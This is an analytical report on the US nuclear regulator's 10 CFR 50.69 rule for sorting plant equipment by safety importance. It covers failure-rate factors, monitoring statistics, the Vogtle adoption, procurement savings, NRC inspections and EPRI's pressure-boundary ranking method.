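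A shared cause of failure can matter much more than a higher failure rate in each component. If two valves each fail twice in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together four times in a million. Tripling both probabilities raises that to 36 in a million. But if one in twenty of the first valve's failures had a cause that also disabled the second, they would fail together 100 times in a million, with no increase in either valve's own failure rate. One in twenty is within the range of 1 to 10 percent that True gave as usual for similar components in one system.

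The PRA already includes such events within a system. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that PRAs normally leave them out between systems, because different designs and service conditions make their contribution negligible. That is reasonable for a plant as it has been run, but less convincing when a change gives valves in different systems the same cheaper supplier or lighter maintenance.

### Where the factor comes from

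The 2001 draft of the guideline proposed multiplying failure rates by 2 to 5. When the committee asked at the 2002 meeting why this was lower than South Texas's factor of 10, True answered that 10 was "just as arbitrary as 5". He pointed to the lack of evidence that lighter treatment changes failure rates much. If the rates barely change, he argued, it is enough to raise each one from the average of its current uncertainty range to the 95th percentile, at the pessimistic end.

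PRA analysts commonly describe this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, then

95th percentile / mean = exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

The ratio is largest when σ is 1.645, where it is about 3.9. Greater uncertainty doesn't raise it further, because the long upper tail also raises the mean. Analysts often express the spread as a range factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. For range factors of 3, 10 and 30, the ratio is 2.4, 3.8 and 3.5. By True's argument, a factor of 4 would be enough for any component, but a factor of 3 would be too low for many.

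At the meeting, Kress identified a more basic flaw in the argument, which assumes that the failure rate stays within its old distribution. Gareth Parry of the NRC staff, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, said that the distribution describes what analysts know about plants as they are now. He called it "intellectually dishonest" to use the distribution to justify changing those plants. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, raised the case of a plant whose failure rates were already at the high end. He also asked what an owner would do if the plant failed at a factor of 3 and passed at 2. True expected that the factor would eventually depend on how much the treatment changed.

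Michael Cheok, another co-author and also on the NRC staff, showed why it should. A standby valve that fails unnoticed stays failed until the next test, so the fraction of time it is unavailable is about λT/2, where λ is its failure rate and T is the time between tests. Extending the interval from 3 months to 15 multiplies that fraction by 5, even if the valve is as well made and maintained as before. If its failure rate also doubled, the fraction would be 10 times as large.

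The advisory committee called the justification for a factor of 5 weak and asked for a better one, according to a 2004 Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting transcript. The final guideline raised the bottom of the range to 3. Under that guideline, the chosen factor must not take the plant over the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the owner's monitoring must be able to detect a change of that size.

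If the factor is meant to test whether the plant is within the limits, the first consideration is circular, because an owner who may choose any factor that passes will always pass. It makes more sense to read the factor as the largest deterioration the plant has been shown to tolerate. The owner must then detect deterioration before it reaches that level, so under this reading most of the protection comes from monitoring.

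Another provision in the guideline could make the test easier to pass. Where an owner will give RISC-1 equipment new attention for accidents beyond its design, the Nuclear Energy Institute says the analyst may need to reduce that equipment's failure probability "by a similar factor". In the invented plant, the shared-cause failure of the two pumps contributes 5×10⁻⁶ a year. Dividing that by 3 would remove 3.3×10⁻⁶, more than the 2.4×10⁻⁶ that sixty separate valves add when their failure probabilities triple. Claiming this reduction would require evidence that the new attention makes the pumps more reliable.

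### Whether special treatment affects failure rates

The guideline's supporters didn't present the factor as a forecast. Stephen Rosen, who had worked on the South Texas programme, told the 2002 meeting that he could not imagine anything that would make every low-ranked component worse at once. True agreed that nobody should treat the resulting core damage frequency as physically real. The Nuclear Energy Institute expects little or no net increase in risk from the whole change.

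This confidence came largely from South Texas's comparison, which had found equivalent failure rates with and without special treatment. Bill Burchill of Exelon, which owned one of the plants that tried out the draft, said the comparison was probably the most extensive evidence available and recalled that it covered about 20,000 components. When asked whether there was conclusive evidence that special treatment did not improve performance, he said there was not. The NRC staff had received the data but had not yet looked at it.

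Besides lacking accident data, the comparison is weak evidence because the two groups of equipment do different work. Safety-related equipment often stands idle between tests, while much commercial equipment runs every day. Equal failure rates could mean that special treatment has no effect, or that it makes up for harder conditions. A better test would follow the same components before and after a plant relaxes their treatment, and some of the plants that later adopted the rule have begun to produce such records.

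### Whether monitoring would detect a threefold rise

The Nuclear Energy Institute's main reply to doubts about the factor is that owners would notice a substantial rise in failures through the plant's corrective action programme long before an entire population of components had deteriorated by a factor of 3 to 5. The sixty valves can be used to check this.

Suppose the owner tests each valve every three months and reviews the results after three years, which is about the shortest usual interval between the reviews the rule requires. That gives 12 tests per valve and 720 in all. The owner investigates if the number of failures reaches an alarm level, set high enough that good valves rarely reach it. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, and assumes that the chance of failure at each test doesn't depend on the time since the last one.

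| Valves and tests over three years | Failures expected now | Expected if tripled | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 valve, every 3 months | 0.024 | 0.072 | 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 60 valves, every 3 months | 1.4 | 4.3 | 4 | 6% | 63% |
| 60 valves, once a year | 0.36 | 1.1 | 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 600 valves, every 3 months | 14 | 43 | 22 | 4% | over 99% |

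An owner can't detect a threefold rise in a single valve's failure rate by counting its failures. Even by counting failures across the sixty valves, the owner would miss a threefold rise more than a third of the time, or about 70 percent of the time with yearly tests, and less frequent testing is one of the savings an owner might want. With tests every three months, the owner would detect a fivefold rise 93 percent of the time.

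The last row supports the Nuclear Energy Institute's argument, since a general decline across hundreds of valves would be obvious. But a decline in one type of valve would be hard to see in the total. If ten of the 600 valves had grease that hardened early and their failure probability tripled, the expected number of failures over three years would rise from 14.4 to 14.9. An owner could count those ten separately, but only after suspecting that they had something in common.

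Plants can also learn from a single failure. A mechanic who opens a failed valve and finds hardened grease can check the other valves the next day without waiting for statistics. The rule requires the owner to find the cause of significant problems and prevent a repeat, which is likely to work better than counting failures when a group of components is small. But this works only if a test reveals the failure and someone judges it significant.

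### What a fixed threshold means

FV and RAW measure a component's importance relative to its plant's total CDF. A component just below an FV of 0.005 therefore accounts for about 5×10⁻⁷ a year at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴, but only 5×10⁻⁹ at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁶. Kress complained in 2002 that fixed thresholds penalised the good plants, which had to keep special treatment on components that would barely matter at a plant with a higher CDF.

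Apostolakis suggested a modified RAW that would divide the CDF after the component's failure by a fixed reference such as 10⁻⁴, instead of by the plant's own CDF. With the threshold still at 2, a component would rank high only if losing it raised the CDF to 2×10⁻⁴. That corresponds to an ordinary RAW of 10 in the invented plant, and far more equipment would rank low as a result.

Parry answered that FV and RAW are only screens, and that the ultimate test is the absolute change in CDF and LERF when every component in the low class becomes less reliable. Kress accepted that this test would catch a class that was too large, but pointed out that it wouldn't help an owner whose class was smaller than it needed to be.

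Southern California Edison had already found that the thresholds could be too loose. Parvis Moieni of the company told the meeting that it had used an FV threshold of 0.005 to choose pumps and valves for less frequent testing. The resulting increase in risk exceeded the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, so the company lowered the threshold to 0.001, which moved some of the equipment out of the low class. The final guideline also offers a lower threshold as a remedy and gives 0.0025 as an example. At that threshold, the thirty pairs of valves in the invented plant would still be in the low class, because each valve's FV is only 0.001.

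Apostolakis also wanted a study showing that components would stay in the same class once analysts accounted for the uncertainty in FV and RAW. He suspected that the uncertainty would make little difference, but objected to assuming so. True and Rosen thought the thresholds were already strict enough, and Rosen called them "extraordinarily timid". Bob Lutz of Westinghouse said the company had recalculated both measures at the 5th and 95th percentiles for its AP600 reactor design, and no component with negligible importance had become important. That result is reassuring about imprecise data at one plant design, but the recalculation didn't test what happens when the treatment of components changes.

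RAW also assumes that a component is certain to fail, which nobody expects lighter treatment to cause. The NRC expects RISC-3 items to keep working "at a reduced level of assurance". If one of the sixty valves were certain to fail, the plant's CDF would rise by 50 percent, but tripling the valve's failure probability would raise CDF by 0.2 percent. Cheok and colleagues concluded that some commonly used importance measures are not realistic measures of sensitivity. They then debated this in the same journal with William Vesely, whose 1983 report had recommended RAW for decisions about reliability assurance.

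The objection applies even more strongly to common-cause events, for which RAW assumes that a whole group is certain to fail. The 2001 draft left most of these events out of the RAW test. Parry criticized the omission because a valve that fails along with others has still failed. True replied that including them would mean reconsidering the threshold of 2. According to Cheok, a limited study for the NRC had found that including them would make four more components important in one plant's model. The final guideline included them, with the separate threshold of 20.

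The best argument for RAW is that the estimate of a component's failure probability may be badly wrong. The invented plant's very reliable valve, which fails once in a million demands, has a RAW of 6. Tripling its failure probability would add only 2×10⁻¹⁰ a year to the CDF, so the whole-class test gives no reason to keep its special treatment. But if its grease hardened and it jammed only under accident pressure, it could pass every routine test and still be almost certain to fail when needed. That would raise the plant's CDF to about 1.2×10⁻⁴ a year, and the increase would be ten times the limit.

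## Vogtle and the plants that followed: adoption, savings and safety record

No plant used the 2004 rule in its first ten years. In December 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the licence of Plant Vogtle, in Burke County, Georgia, making it the first plant allowed to sort its equipment under the rule. Most US reactors now have the same permission. It is much harder to find out how many have used it, or whether equipment under lighter treatment fails more often.

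### Ten years without a user

Adoption was delayed partly because the NRC did not endorse a sorting method until May 2006. An owner that applied earlier would have had to defend its own method. But another four and a half years passed before Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, told the NRC in December 2010 that it meant to apply.

The industry had expected more interest in the rule. EPRI's January 2006 guide listed the systems where the rule should bring the most benefit and said owners could do the sorting with the PRA they already had. Surry and Wolf Creek had begun trial sortings, and engineers from the companies that ran them sat on the guide's steering committee, but neither plant was the first to adopt the rule.

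Cost probably explains much of this, although owners have published little about their reasons. An owner pays for PRA work, the application and the NRC's review before it can relax any requirements, and then saves money only gradually, as it replaces parts. The first applicant also pays to find out what the NRC will accept. In a 2010 letter that fits this explanation, Southern asked for pilot status and a waiver of the review fees, which the NRC granted in June 2011. *History of RIDM in the United States, Challenges and Solutions* (Ferrante, 2026), an EPRI overview of risk-informed decision-making, describes similar obstacles to the wider use of risk assessment. Utilities needed significant resources to prepare submissions, as did the regulator to review them, and there was no established industry standard.

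Southern applied on 31 August 2012, so the review took more than two years, slightly longer than the one for South Texas's exemption request. That is a poor result for a rule meant to spare other owners from repeating South Texas's arguments. The NRC had planned to revise its 2006 guide using lessons from Vogtle, but the 2006 version is still current.

### Sorting and buying at Vogtle

Anderson (2014), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reported that Vogtle's staff had spent over two years on programme development and training when the approval came. They finished sorting the first system five months later.

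| System at Vogtle Units 1 and 2 | Date sorted |
|---|---|
| Containment spray | 14 May 2015 |
| Radiation monitoring | 10 June 2015 |
| Component cooling water | 1 May 2017 |
| Essential chilled water | 1 June 2017 |
| Chemical and volume control | 3 September 2017 |
| Plant safety monitoring | 6 March 2018 |
| Nuclear instrumentation | 29 March 2018 |

The dates come from *Applying 10 CFR50.69 to Nuclear Procurement* (Wysor and Lee, 2019), a presentation by two Southern Nuclear employees. About 70 percent of the safety-related items in these systems were classified as RISC-3, close to the 76 percent that South Texas had ranked low.

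Sorting components produces savings only when the plant then buys, tests or maintains some of them differently. Southern set up a team to make such changes at Vogtle in April 2019, more than four years after the approval and a year after it had sorted the seventh system. The team drew on risk analysis, operations, design, purchasing and several other departments. It chose a chilled-water pump for an early success, partly to learn how the process would work and which procedures needed changing.

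The main change in buying a part is the evidence Southern accepts. Southern used to rely on a supplier with a nuclear quality-assurance programme, and auditors checked that the supplier was controlling the part adequately. For a RISC-3 location, Southern can instead rely on tests or inspections, the supplier's documents, the product's history, or a combination of these. When the part arrives, staff check attributes such as part number, markings, colour and quantity. Southern also keeps its controls against counterfeit parts.

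Wysor and Lee acknowledge that much depends on how a company defines "reasonable confidence", the rule's vaguest phrase. They see no real benefit in using the rule if the company treats it as the same as reasonable assurance, or only slightly lower. They define it as confidence that rests on an engineering evaluation, supported by "facts, actions, knowledge, experience, and/or observations". Almost any competent purchase would meet that definition, so the protection depends on the evaluation itself and on whoever reviews it.

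Southern does not do this for every RISC-3 item. When a planned job needs a part, an analyst checks whether the plant already has one in stock, how much a commercial version would save, whether anyone sells it, and how much engineering work the switch would take. If the switch isn't worthwhile, the plant buys the nuclear-grade part as before. So although Southern is allowed to treat 70 percent of safety-related items differently, the share it has actually treated differently is smaller, and probably much smaller.

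### Approvals and actual use

Anderson expected several more plants to follow, and NEI later organised a campaign. Its bulletin 17-09, *Industrywide Coordinated Licensing of 10 CFR 50.69*, called for every site to apply using a standard template, with an industry committee checking that the applications were consistent. The bulletin covered only licensing and left implementation to a later one, so the campaign was likely to produce more approvals than plants using the rule.

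NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2025 counts 73 applications since 2014 to use 10 CFR 50.69, with 67 approved and 6 under review. Six months earlier, the NRC had counted 70 applications, with 63 approved and 7 under review. The figures are per reactor, so a station with two reactors counts twice. The US has about 95 power reactors, so roughly 70 percent had permission to use the rule by the end of September 2025.

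Owners could use the same risk models for a separate programme, which lets a plant extend some repair deadlines to as much as 30 days based on a risk calculation. The NRC had received 71 applications for that programme, almost as many as for § 50.69. An owner who has improved a PRA for one programme can reuse much of the supporting material in an application for the other. This lowers the cost of applying under § 50.69 and may explain why so many owners asked for a permission they were slow to use.

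The rule's wording does not cover two of Vogtle's reactors, Units 3 and 4. They hold combined licences, a newer type that covers both construction and operation. The rule is open to applicants for these licences but does not mention owners who already have one. In February, the NRC issued exemptions on its own initiative that allow Southern to request use of the rule for both units (NRC, 2026).

There is no public count of how many approved plants have sorted a system, or how many have bought a part or changed a test as a result, only a handful of examples. Besides Vogtle, suppliers and contractors have described purchases or planned purchases at Hatch in Georgia, Limerick in Pennsylvania and Braidwood in Illinois, and at plants belonging to Xcel Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). *10 CFR 50.69 RMS Implementation Case Study* (Gasque, 2025), a contractor's account of replacing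 radiation monitors, describes an unnamed utility that issued its first plant modification under the rule on any system in 2024. Workers were still installing the monitors in August 2025.

### What the savings figures include

The best-documented prices are Southern's own, from Wysor and Lee.

| Part at Vogtle | Nuclear-grade price | Commercial price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential chilled-water pump | about $200,000 | $39,420 to $42,020 | about 80% |
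| One-inch vent valve | about $23,000 | $1,918 | 92% |
| One-inch drain valve | $20,414 | $1,556 | 92% |

The pump needed about 20 hours of engineering work and the vent valve about 10. Even at $200 an hour, the work on the pump would cost only about $4,000. The commercial pump would arrive in 12 to 19 weeks instead of about 38.

Most of the other figures come from companies that sell to nuclear plants. Mohammadian (2026) addressed *Optimizing RMS Design* to customers of Mirion Technologies, which makes radiation monitors and offers versions for RISC-3 use. Gasque credits his figures to the utilities and calls them benefits the utilities have "identified", which could include estimates as well as completed purchases.

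| Plant or owner | Purchase | Reported saving | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch | Service-water piping | $800 a foot | Mohammadian |
| Limerick | Service-water piping for heat removal | $900,000 | Mohammadian |
| Braidwood | 21 two-inch ball valves | $1.2 million | Mohammadian |
| Xcel Energy | Containment spray pump motor | $150,000 each | Gasque |
| TVA | Control-room chiller | $900,000 each | Gasque |
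| TVA | Radiation monitoring system | $9 million each | Gasque |

The Braidwood figure is about $57,000 per valve, nearly three times what Southern saved on each of its small valves. The $9 million is harder to interpret. Gasque describes it as a 15 percent saving, which implies a full price of about $60 million. That might be the cost of replacing every monitor at a large site, but it is too uncertain to use as a typical figure.

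Mohammadian also gives average savings by type of part. They range from 85 percent for pressure gauges to 31 percent for pressure switches, with valves at 79 percent, pumps at 60 percent, and pipe and plate at 37 percent. Southern's three examples all beat the average for their type, as expected of examples chosen for a presentation. Mirion, which as a supplier has little reason to understate the savings, estimates only about 30 percent for its own parts.

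Mohammadian puts the cost of sorting one system at $50,000 to $150,000, with an average of $100,000, and the time at about three months. The savings on one chilled-water pump or five vent valves would more than cover the average cost. A system with several large pumps or many small valves should therefore recover the cost of sorting quickly, as long as those items rank low in safety importance and the plant needs to replace them.

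This comparison leaves out the costs of the licence application, PRA upkeep, new procedures and training. Nobody appears to have published a full account for even one plant. Wysor and Lee list hidden costs twice among their lessons and warn colleagues to be realistic about savings. Some of the costs involve spare parts. If the same valve serves both RISC-1 and RISC-3 locations, the plant may have to stock two versions and keep them apart. It may also already own years' worth of nuclear-grade spares. And a commercial part that needs testing by an outside laboratory can cost as much as the nuclear-grade part it was meant to replace.

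Moving an item back to RISC-1 is another cost. Years after installing a cheap valve, a plant may have to prove that the valve meets the nuclear standard or cut it out of the pipe. Wysor and Lee ask what a plant should do when an item is reclassified this way, but give no answer. South Texas had already faced that problem with a few of its components.

Buying more commercial parts could raise prices or lengthen waits for the most important equipment, classed as RISC-1. Nuclear-grade suppliers maintain their quality-assurance programmes because enough plants pay for them. If plants move 70 percent of their safety-related items to commercial suppliers, the remaining nuclear-grade market may become too small for some of these companies. Wysor and Lee raise this concern, particularly for unusual parts that few companies make. A comparison of valve prices would not include the higher prices or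 longer waits for RISC-1 parts.

Shorter delivery times could improve safety. In 2022, according to Mohammadian, delivery delays left Vogtle without a valve for its main steam isolation equipment. Staff found an equivalent in a distributor's stock and had it on site within two days. If a pump fails and the plant has no spare, the pump stays out of service until a replacement arrives. If the replacement arrives in half the time, the pump could fail twice as often and still be out of service for the same share of the time. This holds only for failures that operators notice at once, not for a standby valve that has jammed unnoticed.

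### What NRC inspectors examine

The NRC approves a plant's sorting process without seeing most of the results, so inspections are its main check on what happens afterwards. NRC's *Inspection Procedure 37060* (2021) assigns the work to a team leader and three inspectors, who should spend a total of 250 to 310 hours on it. The NRC lists a later revision from October 2022.

The 2021 version sets a nominal total of 280 hours. The team spends 90 of them on the plant's procedures, 155 on how the plant sorted and treated three to five systems, and 5 on how the plant finds and corrects problems. Inspectors spend the remaining 30 later, typically after the second refuelling outage following the sorting, checking whether the owner has used its operating experience to update the PRA, the sorting and the treatment.

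Some checks are physical, such as whether RISC-3 valves are in the correct position. Inspectors also check whether the plant has scheduled repairs for corrosion, cracks, missing fasteners and damaged insulation. They check that it stores parts for RISC-1 and RISC-3 locations separately, since a mix-up could put a commercial part where the plant needs a nuclear-grade one. For important equipment, they ask for the evidence supporting the PRA's assumptions, such as that a relief valve designed for steam can also discharge water.

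The industry guideline lets the expert panel decide by simple majority, but the NRC's inspection procedure calls for consensus, and for ranking an item as safety significant if the members cannot agree.

Inspectors checking RISC-3 equipment first look for cases in which something challenged an item's design function, and ask whether the lighter treatment contributed. If they find none, they pick one to three RISC-3 items in each system, at most 15 in total, and verify that the plant follows its own treatment programme for them or has kept the original special treatment. One system at South Texas had about 1,500 items across its two reactors, so a sample this small can show that a plant is ignoring its programme but provides almost no information about failure rates.

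Starting from failures is a sensible use of limited time. But this approach depends on the plant's own records, and the five hours for reviewing them look short. In that time the team must verify that the plant has corrected the conditions that would stop RISC-3 items from working and has looked for causes that several items might share, and must also review the plant's past audits. The NRC does not require its regional offices to inspect a programme again once they have found it acceptable, although every visit made under the procedure includes a review of corrective actions.

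There appears to be no public fleet-wide summary of these inspections' findings. Individual inspection reports may well contain violations or describe items that moved to a higher class, so the lack of a summary is not evidence that the inspections found no problems. The NRC and the industry held a workshop on the rule in March 2025, and about 400 people attended. According to the NRC's account, industry speakers discussed the safety benefits, but the account includes no failure data.

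### Whether RISC-3 equipment fails more often

South Texas left open whether special treatment makes equipment more reliable. Ten years of use after 2014 could have begun to answer that question, but no one seems to have published a comparison of failure rates before and after a plant relaxed its treatment. The rule makes such a comparison harder for outsiders, because owners no longer have to report RISC-3 failures to the NRC under the defect and event rules. The data stay in the plants' own systems unless an owner shares them.

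The NRC tells its inspectors that it is "difficult to establish a cause and effect" between particular changes in treatment and changes in reliability. An owner who sees failures rising therefore has to respond even if no one can prove that the cheaper parts caused them.

The absence of accidents is almost no evidence either way. Suppose all 67 approved reactors had used the rule fully for ten years, or 670 reactor-years, which is far more than they have. If each had the invented plant's CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.013. If relaxed treatment had raised every plant's CDF by the full 10⁻⁵ that the NRC allows, the expected number would be 0.020. In both cases, there would very likely be no accidents.

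Routine tests are far more informative if plants pool their results. Suppose a plant has replaced 20 low-ranked valves with commercial ones, each valve fails twice in 1,000 tests, and staff test each one every three months. The table shows the chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate after three years, for one such plant and for 25 that pool their results. The calculation uses the same method as the one for sixty valves in the previous section.

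| Data | Tests | Failures expected at the old rate | Expected if doubled | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant, 20 valves | 240 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2 | 8% | 25% |
| 25 plants, 500 valves | 6,000 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 4% | 87% |

A single plant would miss the doubling in failure rate three times out of four, but the 25 plants together would usually detect it with only 20 replaced valves each. The small number of items under relaxed requirements is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems. The plants lack a common record of which items have changed, how they changed and how often they have failed since.

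Plants replace valves that are old or broken, so a replacement may fail less often simply because it is new. A fair comparison would be with a new nuclear-grade valve doing the same job at a similar plant. Owners also choose which parts to switch. Wysor and Lee expected them to begin mostly with mechanical parts such as valves, fittings, pumps and motors, because electrical parts raised harder questions about earthquakes, accident conditions and connections to important systems. A good record for the early purchases would therefore not show that electrical parts would do as well.

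"Lighter treatment" also covers several different changes. According to Mohammadian, the monitors that Mirion sells for RISC-3 use are physically the same as its safety-related ones but come with less paperwork. There is little reason to expect them to fail more often, unless the extra checks used to catch defective units. Southern's new vent valve came from a different manufacturer, and its drain valve met an ordinary industrial standard instead of the nuclear one. Other savings come from doing preventive maintenance less often or not at all, which can make equipment less reliable whoever made it. An average over all RISC-3 items could look reassuring because most of them were physically unchanged, even while the few with less maintenance were becoming less reliable.

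Mohammadian puts the average saving on grease and lubricant at 75 percent, among the highest of any category. The sums are probably small, and the cheaper grease may be the same product without the nuclear paperwork. But if it hardened sooner, it could affect valves in several systems at once, and routine tests might not reveal the problem.

Sharing failure reports between plants would help with faults that tests can reveal, and the case for it has become stronger since 2004. The NRC had ended defect reporting for RISC-3 parts partly because it expected each plant to treat them differently. By 2019, however, groups representing the owners of both main US reactor types planned to identify common components, share treatment plans and promote consistent purchasing specifications across the industry, according to Wysor and Lee. If those plans succeed, many plants will install the same commercial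 valve, and a defect found at one will matter to the others.

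## Pipes and software: components with poor failure estimates

Plant owners can estimate how often valves and pumps fail because they have thousands of them and test them regularly. They have no comparable record for pipes, which rarely break, or for software, which fails because of design errors that routine tests may never trigger. Owners still have to sort both, and FV and RAW are not enough on their own.

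### Ranking a pipe by the damage its break would do

A pipe's only safety function is to hold pressure, which engineers call a passive function. The pipes, tanks, valve bodies and heat exchangers that perform it make up the plant's pressure boundary, and they rarely have their own basic events in the PRA. A pipe break usually appears as an initiating event, and a single event, such as a feedwater break inside the containment, may represent many lengths of pipe. RAW's assumption that a component is certain to fail has no clear meaning for an initiating event, because an initiating event has a yearly frequency rather than a probability of failing on demand.

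The industry guideline referred owners to Code Case N-660, a ranking method from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). According to Biro and colleagues, the method ranked almost all passive equipment high in trials, so owners could relax requirements on very little of it. Arkansas Nuclear One modified the method for its Unit 2, and the NRC approved the result in April 2009. Vogtle used the modified method for its 2014 approval, and by July 2025 every other owner that had applied to use 10 CFR 50.69 had used it too.

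The analyst assumes that a length of pipe breaks, then calculates the chance that the break leads to core damage (the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP) and the chance that it leads to a large early release (the conditional large early release probability, or CLERP). The pipe ranks high if its CCDP is above 10⁻⁴ or its CLERP is above 10⁻⁵. The analyst also counts the backup trains that the break would leave unharmed, much as in the defense-in-depth matrix, and must reconcile the count with the calculation if they disagree. A pipe whose break would leave no backup always ranks high. The pipe also ranks high if it fails any of ten further conditions, one of which is that its break would not disable a basic safety function, even indirectly by flooding a room.

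A pipe's ranking doesn't depend on how often the pipe might break. Biro and colleagues give a good reason for calling this omission conservative. Relaxing inspection and repair may change how often a pipe breaks but not what happens afterwards, so it can't undermine the ranking. The ranking of the paired valves in the whole-class test had no such protection. However, a pipe's CCDP still depends on the backup equipment, some of which may itself be in RISC-3.

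The drawback is that a pipe likely to break once in ten million years gets the same rank as one likely to break once in a century, if the consequences are equal.

### EPRI's list of important pipes

EPRI submitted a replacement method, report 3002025288, in August 2023. The NRC's safety evaluation is dated July 2025, and the agency counted the review as complete in September. Under this method, the owner evaluates the whole plant's pressure boundary once instead of one system at a time. EPRI's *Increase Operational Flexibility of Pressure Boundary Components* (2020), a web page that now cites the approved version, estimates that the older evaluations cost $20,000 to $40,000 per system and that the new one costs under $1 million per site.

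The 2004 rule requires owners to sort entire systems. The NRC staff agreed to treat the pressure boundary as a system because its parts have only one function, so the analyst cannot overlook other functions. A valve can therefore have a low-ranked body and high-ranked moving parts. The staff said an owner could not group all the plant's pumps into a "system" in the same way, because a pump's function depends on the system it serves.

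Most of the sorting comes from a list that is the same for every plant.

| Criterion | What ranks high |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ASME Class 1 equipment, which includes the main reactor cooling circuit |
| 2 to 4 | Types of piping that several plants' inspection programmes had commonly found important |
| 5 | Parts of the path to the ultimate heat sink, such as a river or reservoir, whose failure would cut off that cooling completely |
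| 6 | Tanks and vessels that support emergency core cooling, with their piping up to the first isolation valve |
| 7 | The condensate storage tank for backup feedwater, unless the plant has an independent source of water |
| 8 | Intermediate cooling systems in which one break would disable every train |
| 9 | Heat exchangers whose failure could let reactor coolant bypass the containment |
| 10 | Other heat exchangers that could affect several systems, if a further evaluation ranks them high |
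| 11 | Anything that exceeds the risk limits in the plant's own PRA |
| 12 | Supports for high-ranked pipes and components, if the owner sorts supports at all |

An item that meets none of the criteria is initially ranked low in safety importance. The analyst then checks it against fires, earthquakes and other hazards, and the expert panel reviews the result. The panel can't lower the ranking of an item that meets any of the first eleven criteria.

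Under Criterion 11, an item ranks high if its breaks contribute more than 10⁻⁶ a year to core damage frequency (CDF) or 10⁻⁷ a year to large early release frequency (LERF). It also ranks high if its conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is above 10⁻² or its conditional large early release probability (CLERP) is above 10⁻³. A pipe's contribution to CDF is its break frequency multiplied by its CCDP. Four hypothetical pipes show how these limits differ from those of 2009.

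| Pipe | Breaks per year | CCDP | Contribution to CDF per year | 2009 limit on CCDP | EPRI's limits on CDF and CCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁸ | Below | Below |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁸ | High | Below |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻² | 5×10⁻⁹ | High | High, by CCDP |
| 4 | 10⁻³ | 2×10⁻³ | 2×10⁻⁶ | High | High, by contribution |

The contribution limit serves the same purpose as FV, and the CCDP limit the same purpose as RAW. Both limits are absolute, so a pipe's rank doesn't rise just because the rest of the plant has become safer. But the contribution limit is loose at a safe plant. At the invented plant, which has a CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, a contribution of 10⁻⁶ a year corresponds to an FV of 0.05, ten times the threshold for a valve.

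The limits seldom add equipment to the list. The NRC staff compared the method with existing rankings at a range of plants and found nothing that criterion 11 would have added. They found one earlier case, at the Palisades plant in Michigan, where main steam piping contributed more than 10⁻⁶ a year. Biro and colleagues accept criterion 11 only as a backup to the first ten, and say it could not identify the important equipment on its own.

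### What NRC staff asked about rare, severe breaks

EPRI's original version was looser because it had the same limits on contributions to CDF and LERF but no separate limits on CCDP or CLERP. Two other criteria multiplied a pipe's contribution by its CCDP or CLERP. As a result, a pipe whose break was certain to damage the core could still rank low if it was expected to break only about once in 100 million years.

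NRC's *Regulatory Audit Report* records that staff asked how the "hard" thresholds allowed for uncertainty and how the method dealt with rare breaks with severe consequences. Staff had found many items in Class 3, ASME's lowest tier of safety equipment, that the 2009 method ranked high but EPRI's first version would have ranked low. These items were in areas where a break could flood important equipment, and their CCDPs were above 10⁻⁴.

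EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) reproduces the staff's formal question, which explains why a low break frequency did not reassure them. Once such a pipe was in RISC-3, its owner could patch it with a nonmetallic repair that had little operating experience, or replace it with lower-quality material. The break frequency in the PRA might then be wrong, because it was estimated for the pipe before the change. The staff asked EPRI either to justify its treatment of items with a CCDP above 10⁻⁴ or to set minimum repair standards for them.

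EPRI dropped the two multiplied criteria, added the limits on CCDP and CLERP, and reworded criteria 5 and 8 to cover trains lost to flooding or spray. The new limits are a hundred times higher than the 2009 ones. EPRI argued that a severe consequence is not the same as a high risk, and that for a rare event, one remaining way of keeping the plant safe is enough. The numbers are consistent with this argument. A typical train is unavailable about one time in a hundred, so a CCDP of 10⁻² means roughly that one full train survives the break, and 10⁻⁴ means that two do, if they fail independently.

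The staff worried about pipes like Pipe 2. Its break frequency would have to rise twentyfold before its contribution reached 10⁻⁶ a year, but nobody knows how an untried repair would change that frequency. Biro and colleagues considered a rise of several orders of magnitude unlikely. They also reasoned that the two limits together cap a low-ranked pipe's break frequency at 10⁻⁴ a year, but that is true only of a pipe right at the CCDP limit. Pipe 1, for example, could break once in 1,000 years and still rank low.

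The method includes the usual whole-class test, which triples the break frequencies of all low-ranked items. The staff doubted the factor of 3 on much the same grounds as Gareth Parry had in 2002, because nobody had given a technical basis for estimating how often pipes would break under the new treatment. Breaks are also so rare that one or two could raise the break frequency for a type of piping by more than that factor. The staff still accepted the test as reasonable because they expected most replacements to be the same part with less paperwork. They declined to approve the factor for passive equipment in general and concluded that the method would be acceptable even without the test.

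Pipe breaks are too rare for a count of them to show whether their frequency has risen. If 67 reactors each had ten pipes like pipe 2, they could expect 0.07 breaks among them in ten years, or 0.2 if the frequency tripled, and the most likely number in either case is zero. An owner has to look for pipes that are wearing thin, so the most valuable part of the method may be one of its prerequisites, that the plant have strong programmes against corrosion and erosion.

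Biro and colleagues attached no formal conditions to the approval, but the method comes with several requirements of its own:

- The PRA must include internal flooding and pressure-boundary failures, and the owner must keep it up to date.
- An owner whose corrosion and erosion programmes depart from the industry examples must justify them to the NRC.
- Drains, flood alarms and watertight doors can't rank low until the owner shows that losing them would not change the results.
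- The owner must follow the rest of the industry guideline.

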